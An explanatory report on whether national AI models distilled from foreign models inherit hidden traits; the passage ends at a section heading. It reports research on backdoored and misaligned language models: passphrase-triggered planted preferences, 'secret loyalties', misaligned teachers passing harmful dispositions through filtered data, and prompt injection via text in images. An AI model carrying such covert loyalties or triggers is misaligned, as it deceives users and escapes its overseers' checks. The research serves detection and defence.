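# Whether national AI models distilled from foreign models inherit hidden traits

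## Distillation, hidden traits and the question at issue

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies use the technique to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A government can also use it, by putting questions to a foreign model and training its own model on the answers.

Distillation appeals to a state that wants a foreign model's abilities but does not trust its maker. Running the foreign model itself means accepting whatever its developer put there, deliberately or by accident, including a bias towards the developer's country or a fault that appears only on a signal. With distillation, the state imports only text, because it trains its own model on the foreign model's answers. Several governments already fund their own language models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives as examples Singapore's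 SEA-LION, made for the languages of Southeast Asia, and Switzerland's Apertus. It is still disputed whether text alone can transmit a hidden trait, meaning a disposition of the teacher model that a reader of its outputs would not notice.

### How a language model writes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a function from the text so far to a probability for every token that could come next, in the definition of *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). The numbers that fix this function are the model's weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe the final step. The network gives each token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

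P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less random. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A page of prose takes several hundred draws. A model's dispositions affect its text by shifting these probabilities, and most of the shifts are far too small to see in any one answer.

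Developers set the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during pre-training, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, adjusting the weights to make similar responses more probable.

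Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. The most common shortcut is LoRA, which freezes a large table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers studying hidden traits usually train their student models with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes one well-known form of trait transfer to that choice.

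### Distillation step by step

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for distilling a teacher such as GPT-5 or Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot get. The developer first chooses prompts, which in *SODA* came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher (GPT-5-Chat in *SODA*) and stores the answers. Developers usually filter out refusals, broken formatting and wrong answers, and a wary developer can also remove anything that looks like propaganda or sabotage. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the pairs of prompts and answers. This training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, but does not train the student to predict the prompt.

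Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A careful official could read that many in a week or two. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of 52,000 prompts, which it calls a realistic scale for this kind of training. Software would have to do the reading for a set that large.

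The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Authorised distillation is done inside a company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use and has become a matter of dispute between the United States and China. The distinction is legal and commercial, and a student model learns the same things from the same answers whether or not the developer permitted it.

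### Hard and soft distillation

How much the student sees of the teacher varies. In soft distillation it sees, at each point in the text, the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Training then shrinks the gap between the teacher's probabilities p_T and the student's p_S, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ_a p_T(a | s) · log [ p_T(a | s) / p_S(a | s) ]

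Here s is the text so far and a ranges over the vocabulary. Hard distillation trains the student only on the token a* that the teacher generated, by minimising −log p_S(a* | s).

Hard distillation reveals much less per token, but the difference narrows over many tokens. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hard loss, averaged over the teacher's possible choices, equals the divergence above plus a constant that the student cannot affect. With unlimited data, both methods therefore train toward the same student, though with finite data and a small student they can produce different results. Suppose that a teacher with some trait writes "seven" at a certain point 33% of the time, and that without the trait it would do so 30% of the time. It takes roughly a thousand answers to the same prompt to tell the two teachers apart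 by counting. So a large amount of plain text contains much of the information that the probabilities would have shown directly.

Paid interfaces usually permit only hard distillation. Some return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, out of vocabularies that often exceed 100,000, and the number returned is falling. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists 20 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which return them only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20 probabilities, including some endpoints for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the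 teacher is an open-weight model, the interface hardly matters, because the adopting state can run the model on its own machines and record every probability.

Developers also withhold part of the text their models produce. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and that companies typically obscure it in full. Claude's interface can return a summary of the model's thinking, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. A student model trained on such a teacher's output therefore learns from final answers and perhaps summaries, unless the distiller finds a way to extract the hidden reasoning.

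### Three routes to a national model

A state that builds its own AI from a foreign model's outputs or weights (an adopting state) can do so in three main ways. These differ in whether the teacher and student have a shared base, meaning that both were developed from the same base model and so started from the same weights.

On the own-base route, the state pre-trains its own model and then fine-tunes it on a foreign model's answers. It imports no foreign weights, and the teacher and student don't share a base model. This route is expensive. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that Malaysia is the only country in Southeast Asia to have built a model, ILMU, from scratch.

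In the further-training route, the state downloads an open-weight foreign model and trains it on local documents, human-written examples or the answers of an unrelated model. There may be no teacher, or only one from another model family, so no teacher shares the national model's base. But the national model starts with the foreign model's weights, so it can inherit traits already in them without any training text that transmits those traits.

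On the same-family route, the state downloads foreign weights and then trains them on answers from a model of the same line. For example, it might train a Qwen base model on the answers of a larger or more polished Qwen model. This is the route that can give the teacher and student a shared base, but only if the teacher was trained from the same weights that the state downloaded. A developer's 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models have different weights even though they share a brand name.

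States often use foreign weights. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, draws on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China that he compiled with colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Of 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose how they were made. Of these, 17 were trained from scratch, 19 were built on an existing open-weight base, and 4 used both methods. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. These figures cover only the use of weights, and a project that pre-trains its own network may still fine-tune it on a foreign model's answers. Sources also classify projects inconsistently. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists SEA-LION among the models that governments have built, while Chavez counts it as a user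 of Qwen.

K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, combines downloaded weights with distillation. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (*K2-Think*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, an existing public set of reasoning traces. Whether teacher and student shared a base depends on which base model was used to build the model that wrote the traces. This question arises whenever a developer uses a distillation set made by someone else.

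### Four kinds of hidden trait

The least alarming traits are incidental preferences. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model prompted to love owls could pass on that preference through lists of numbers alone, a result summarised in Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A preference for owls is harmless, but a preference for a foreign politician or supplier is the same sort of trait and would matter in a model that advises civil servants.

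General dispositions, such as deceptiveness or a readiness to flatter or to help with harmful requests, affect a model's conduct across many subjects. In the same work, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one disposed to harmful conduct, gave harmful answers even though the experimenters had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

Other behaviours stay hidden until a particular input, the trigger, activates them. Such a behaviour is called a backdoor if someone planted it. For example, a coding assistant could write sound programs until a prompt names a certain ministry. Draganov and colleagues built a milder version, in which the student showed its planted preference only after a passphrase. Ordinary testing is poor at finding triggered behaviours because the tester has to happen to use the trigger.

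Marks of origin are traits that the teacher's owner wants the student to pick up. A watermark, for example, is a statistical pattern put into a model's text so that the text can later be recognised, and a student that learns the pattern can be traced to its teacher. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) proposes a watermark in the chain of thought. Its detector uses the 40 most likely tokens at each point, more than the 20 that commercial interfaces commonly show. A watermark does not harm the adopting state's citizens, but one that survives distillation is valuable evidence because it is a hidden property that passed from teacher to student.

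### Cleansing or inheritance

According to the cleansing hypothesis, distillation does not pass on hidden traits. A state that takes the own-base route imports no foreign weights, so it does not import anything hidden in them. It imports text instead, which inspectors can read, search and prune before training, whereas downloaded weights cannot be inspected in a comparable way. Fulcrum adds that models such as Llama come without their full training data, which limits how confident users can be in them for critical uses.

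Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence on this side in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small network on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean with standard methods, and then distilled it into a network with fresh random weights. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the suppressed original recovered the language quickly. The distilled student did so much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a network that had never been trained on Korean. They also trained the original bilingual network to match the outputs of an English-only one. It matched them almost perfectly but still regained Korean quickly. Old weights can therefore hold an ability that no longer appears in the outputs, which is a reason to expect the further-training route to carry over more hidden traits than the own-base route.

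Lee and colleagues' teacher had almost stopped showing its knowledge of Korean, so a student had little to imitate. Their result therefore does not settle what happens when a trait skews the teacher's everyday answers, which is the case the inheritance hypothesis addresses. The hypothesis holds that the skew survives in the teacher's choice of words, where readers do not see it and a filter that looks for meaning misses it, and that a student trained to reproduce those words also reproduces the skew and with it the trait.

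Draganov and colleagues have the strongest demonstration. They told a teacher model, Google's Gemma-3, to love the United Kingdom and to answer everyday prompts briefly, then removed every answer in which a word list or an AI judge found a trace of the country. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from another family, on the remaining answers, it still developed a marked preference for the United Kingdom. Their worry is "secret loyalties", models that covertly serve a particular actor. The experiment suits that worry because they planted the trait deliberately and every answer in the main training sets came from the teacher under that instruction. It is weaker evidence about dispositions that nobody planted, which may be fainter.

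A fair test of the hypotheses compares two students that start from the same base and train in the same way on answers to the same prompts. The first student's training answers come from a teacher with the trait, and the second's come from the same teacher without it. The transfer rate is how often the first student shows the trait on test questions, compared with the second. The cleansing hypothesis predicts no difference for any of the four kinds of trait, even after a determined attempt to draw the trait out. The inheritance hypothesis predicts a difference that survives filtering. If the difference appears only when teacher and student share a base, a state that pre-trained its own network would be largely safe, but one that took the same-family route would not. Cloud and colleagues' finding that transfer mainly occurs between copies of the same model is evidence for this last possibility,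 while Draganov and colleagues' result is evidence against it.

Even when a test finds no difference, the text may contain a trait that the student did not pick up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from lists of numbers, although training on those lists had not changed the student. When they altered the training method, for instance by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into numbers, the trait appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. A set of answers that was harmless to one developer's student may therefore affect another's if the second developer trains differently.

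## The record of who trains on whose outputs

American companies and agencies have accused at least six Chinese developers of training their models on American ones. Most of the evidence is in server logs that only the accusers can see. These logs can show who queried an American model, but not what data was used to train the finished Chinese model. Chinese research papers help fill that gap because they name the teacher model, the student model and sometimes the number of training examples.

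### The accusations, from OpenAI's complaint to Kimi K3

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Within days, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. TechYes reports that OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 letter to American lawmakers, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

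Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, is far more detailed. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans, and noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. This is good evidence that the three laboratories collected Claude's answers, but Anthropic could not see how many they kept or at what stage of training they used them.

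The requests also differed in what they could pass on. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in another model's reinforcement learning. A student trained this way never sees Claude's wording, so it could inherit biases in Claude's judgement but not in its choice of words. In other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives the student reasoning in Claude's own words. DeepSeek also collected politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using a foreign model to give its own models a disposition that DeepSeek had chosen.

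*Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion. A third of the exchanges' total would be 8 to 21 times as large as that set, although the report says it would be larger by orders of magnitude. The laboratories' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges, which would come to between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens if they were of average length, less than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax's share would be 118 to 314 billion. Anthropic's figures suggest that MiniMax drew heavily on Claude and DeepSeek much less, although DeepSeek may have relied on other teacher models.

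On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US models. He made the accusation in a memorandum to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Particle.news' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy U.S. AI Models* notes that he named no firms. Kratsios also argued that distillation can strip away a teacher's guardrails, and Anthropic likewise expects illicitly distilled models to lose its safeguards. This is plausible where the distiller removes refusals before training, since the student then has no refusals to imitate. But the student may still inherit dispositions that show faintly in every answer.

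Anthropic's largest accusation concerned Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic made it in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, carried by Euronext, that Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators wanted Claude's skill in software engineering and multi-step reasoning tasks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Other countries build on Qwen, so if Alibaba trained a later Qwen model on Claude's answers from these exchanges,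 a government that downloads it could get a model with some of Claude's habits.

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

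Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared, and eWeek dates a restriction on the model to 12 June. Five weeks is too short to collect a large body of answers and then pre-train a leading model on it, but long enough to collect answers and fine-tune an existing network. If the charge is true, Fable 5's answers most likely entered K3 in the last stages of training.

### The advisory of September 2026

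The fullest official list of who distills from whom is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also advise American companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

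The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development, but that cannot be true by volume. DeepSeek's technical report says that V3, the general model on which it built R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny fraction of one per cent. They could still have a large effect, because fine-tuning comes last and strongly influences how a model answers. But the agencies publish no logs or training data that would show how large that effect is.

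The agencies' list has twelve entries for models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them came out after V3 and R1 did. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only two of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last three came out after the agencies' own end date. The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

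DeepSeek reuses model names, which explains part of the mismatch. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and the final V3.2 in December. Teacher models released in the spring could have contributed to the May version of R1, and later ones to V3.2. But neither version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after May.

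The entries for other companies have smaller faults. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, which is possible because K2 came out in July 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o. But the list of 18 teachers for Moonshot includes the same model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and as Nano Banana, Google's nickname for it. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. The list of teachers for MiniMax's M2, which was released in October 2025, includes Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November, so only a later update of M2 could have used it.

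The lists appear to record which models each company queried over a year or more, not which ones were used to train a particular student. The advisory alone therefore can't establish which teachers' traits to look for in R1. But if the agencies are right about even half the entries, companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot learned from several teachers made by several American developers. Habits that all the teachers share would then appear throughout the student's training text, unlike one teacher's quirks, which would appear in only part of it.

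### What Chinese documents add

In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents, job advertisements and government policies, in an article AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). According to the documents, Chinese researchers get answers, code and solutions to hard problems from American models, companies write software to automate the work, and specialist staff prepare the results for training smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

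Alibaba's cloud division has published distillation software. *EasyDistill* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that generates training data, fine-tunes a student model and can then train it further with reinforcement learning. The toolkit supports both hard and soft distillation, which the paper calls "black-box" and "white-box".

Two papers in the Reuters review describe using GPT models to help train smaller ones. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working together on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model to organise such tasks.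 Such papers are stronger evidence than accusations because the researchers are reporting their own work. But they mostly cover research models, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to publish less about their flagship products.

Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, found no Chinese government document that instructs companies to distil American models. Beijing encourages distillation in general as a way to spread AI through industry. Reuters cites the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a policy package that eight agencies issued in January.

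### Denials, and the dispute over how much distillation explains

The Chinese government first replied directly to the Kimi K3 charge in the Ministry of Commerce's *Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The spokesperson said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American releases and Chinese ones. That is a fair objection to the idea that distillation alone produced K3, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on Claude's answers, since fine-tuning takes much less time.

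Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Outsiders can't check the denial or the accusation without K3's training data. Chinese officials took a softer line in private than the ministry did. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

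The ministry's claim about American practice has some support. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry standard. He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because he thinks some Chinese laboratories were wrong to abuse their access to the models, not to distill them. He also notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers are also building products directly on Chinese open models. An American model trained on Qwen's answers may therefore be learning indirectly from another American model, such as Claude or GPT.

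Lambert also shows that a model's ancestry can quickly become hard to define. A developer might use GPT to write examples for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text, use that small model to process a huge archive, and then train a new model from scratch on the archive. He asks whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT. Very little of the text would be in GPT's own words, so it would be unlikely to carry a hidden skew in GPT's wording, but GPT's errors about how to read a page could survive.

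Analysts disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. A US official who knew of the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation but that several other factors were at least as important (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She added that public information does not show how much distillation contributes.

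The Center for a New American Security considers the existing evidence sufficient for policymakers to act, but concedes that no outsider can measure the effect of distillation. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The data are also unavailable. A direct test for inherited traits in K3 or R1 would face the same obstacles.

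A model could owe most of its skill to its developer's own engineers and still pick up a teacher model's dispositions from a small fine-tuning set. How much the teacher's outputs improved the model's abilities therefore does not show whether it inherited the teacher's traits.

### One pipeline, step by step

The best-documented case is a small academic one. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) wanted to show how easily a laboratory could imitate o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. They used what their title calls "simple distillation", and they criticise other groups for using the method without disclosing it.

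Reuters names the teacher as o1. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, specifies o1-mini, a smaller version. OpenAI hid o1-mini's chain of thought and showed users only a summary, so the researchers asked the model to expand the summary into fuller reasoning. The student would then learn from this expanded version, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

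For the bilingual set, the researchers selected about 5,000 of these answers and had a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. The final set had 10,750 examples in English and Chinese. They then used the whole set to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

In the same project, a distilled Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored higher than o1-preview on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *Scaling of Search and Learning* cautions that this does not mean the student surpassed its teacher, since o1-mini also beats o1-preview on that test.

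The tests outside mathematics are more relevant to hidden traits. The student was trained on answers to mathematical problems, yet it became less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who was wrong, and its scores on safety tests changed too. Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison student on similar answers from a teacher with different dispositions, so the changes may not have come from o1-mini's dispositions. Practice at long, self-checking reasoning might make any model less ready to agree.

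A short description such as "Qwen distilled from o1" would also leave out two features of the pipeline. There were two teachers, because GPT-4o mini translated the Chinese half of the examples and so chose their wording. A skew in o1-mini's choice of English words might not survive translation, and GPT-4o mini could add a skew of its own. The training set was also tiny, though large enough to change how the model behaved. At 2,000 tokens per example, it would total about 21 million tokens, less than one part in 800,000 of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5.

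### Military and policing uses

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, he argues that researchers tied to the army and the police are distilling Western models. The Foundation shared its research with Reuters, which verified the papers and added about two dozen cases of its own, bringing the total to more than 80 papers and patents. Three of the papers Cheung describes clearly involve an institution with military or police links distilling an American language model. Several of his endnotes are out of order, so identifying these papers requires matching the titles to his descriptions.

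The closest example of a state that distrusts foreign models but distills from one is the work of Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, whose researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to Reuters' August report in AsiaOne, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on those summaries to run entirely inside Chinese military networks. Cheung quotes their finding that the student's summaries did not differ significantly from the teacher's in accuracy, completeness or concision. This tested whether the student had learned the task. Finding a hidden trait would have required a different kind of test, such as checking whether the student tends to leave a certain type of flaw out of its summaries. The unit's identity is uncertain. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit,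 while Cheung infers from its number that it may belong to the Rocket Force.

In the second case, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They generated eight answers to each question with OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results to improve another model. The corrections filtered out weak reasoning, which leaves a harmless-looking quirk of style in place.

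The third paper comes from the North University of China, which has roots in the weapons industry. Researchers there used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They proposed using it for social-media monitoring and content moderation. Cheung's text attaches this description to an endnote about military command systems, but the matching title, on classifying text with limited data and hardware, is three entries earlier. Because a classifier outputs only a label, it could hardly pass on a fondness for a country in conversation, but it could reproduce Claude's bias about which posts are objectionable.

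Other papers in the review support a narrower conclusion than Cheung draws. He cites work at the University of Science and Technology of China as an effort to hide the origins of a distilled model. The title in his endnote describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The attack uses distillation to make a tampered contribution harder to notice. This is relevant to planted triggers, but it doesn't involve copying a Western model. Cheung also describes military researchers removing watermarks from student models, but the paper he cites is about watermark attacks on neural networks in general. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude followed commands hidden as text in pictures of tanks. The experiment concerned prompt injection, which means smuggling commands into a model's input, and involved no student model.

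Judging by their titles, two more papers are surveys. One, from the Army Engineering University, covers ways to defeat models' safety training, and the other, from a state electronics group, covers cyber-threat analysis. In a third paper, researchers from the Air Force Engineering University and other military bodies used distillation to build a stand-in for another model and to practise attacks on the copy. Such a stand-in can reveal weaknesses in its teacher model without being deployed.

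Much of the remaining military work uses distillation to shrink a model. The National University of Defence Technology did this with an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea, according to Reuters in AsiaOne. Most of the policing research distils Chinese models, according to Cheung. In one example, engineers compressed a large security model to run inside street cameras. Such systems could inherit traits from an American model only if their Chinese teacher model had learned from one.

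Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. The three clear cases are weak evidence that the practice is systematic, and the teacher models they used were already old when the papers appeared. Cheung reasonably attributes the models' age to Chinese journals taking one to two years to publish, which means the literature shows the minimum that these institutions can do now.

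### National models that start from foreign weights

Outside China, governments and companies that want a model for their own language often start with the weights of a foreign model, and several also train on answers from foreign models.

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION model on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen version of November 2025 started from Qwen3-32B, which AI Singapore trained further for Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba had released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, months before either of the distillation campaigns that the American agencies and Anthropic attribute to the company, so those campaigns cannot have affected this version of SEA-LION. Earlier distillation might have, since Alibaba's researchers were already training smaller Qwen models on GPT-4's answers by that spring.

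In July 2025, South Korea's SK Telecom released A.X 4.0, a Korean-language model built on Qwen2.5. The government was then starting a competition to develop a sovereign model. In January 2026, the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the five contestants, after it had used Qwen's weights in the part of its model that processes images. The ministry was checking for borrowed weights, so a contestant could pass with its own network even if it had fine-tuned that network on a foreign model's answers.

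Japan's Swallow models come from the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a state research institute. The developers continued Llama 3.1's pre-training on Japanese text, then taught it to follow instructions with answers from another model. At first these answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family. Later versions kept a Llama base but used answers from a model in a different family, Google's Gemma 2 27B. In both cases an AI judge chose the best of several answers. Even Llama 3.1 405B did not share a base with its students, which were smaller Llama models.

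Qatar's Fanar includes a 9-billion-parameter model, which its developers built by further pre-training Google's Gemma 2 9B on about a trillion tokens of Arabic and English. Google had trained Gemma 2 9B by soft distillation from one of its larger models, so Fanar's model learned indirectly from a teacher that its developers had not chosen and could not examine. K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, has a similar gap in its known origins because its developers used reasoning traces that someone else had collected.

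### The conditions that bear on inheritance

Laboratory experiments usually have one teacher, one student and a training set whose origin the researchers know completely. Real cases vary in whose base model the student started from, how many teachers it had, what share of its training data they supplied and how the developers filtered the teachers' answers. When these records describe filtering, the developers were selecting for quality, and none of the records describes a search for hidden traits.

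| Student | Whose base | Teachers | Share of the training data | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | DeepSeek's own | Twelve alleged, of which at least eight came out after R1's first release | Undisclosed; Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Undisclosed |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax's own | Several Claude and Gemini models alleged | Undisclosed; Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude | Undisclosed |
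| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Claude Fable 5 alleged; Moonshot denies distillation | Undisclosed; the dates point to late fine-tuning | Undisclosed |
| Huang and colleagues' student | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | o1-mini, with GPT-4o mini as translator | All 10,750 examples in the last stage; a minute part of the whole | Selection of about 5,000 answers |
| Unit 96941's code summariser | A Chinese model | GPT-3.5 | Summaries of code; number not reported | Not reported |
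| SEA-LION, Qwen version | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Any that Alibaba used for the base; later ones unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swallow, Llama 3.1 versions | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 405B, later Gemma 2 27B | Much of the instruction stage | An AI judge picked the best answers |
| Fanar, 9-billion version | Google's Gemma 2 9B | A larger Google model, through the base | The pre-training of the base | Unclear |
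| K2-Think | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | The model behind a public set of reasoning traces | The fine-tuning set | Partly in the hands of the set's makers |

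## Theory: why imitation can carry more than the text says

A student model that learns only to copy a teacher's answers about arithmetic might still pick up the teacher's politics, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. Changing those weights to improve the answers about arithmetic also slightly alters the answers to every other question. A theorem by Alex Cloud and colleagues describes which way those other answers move when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the probabilities of whole answers, and predicts some transfer between unrelated models too.

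### The theorem for a shared base

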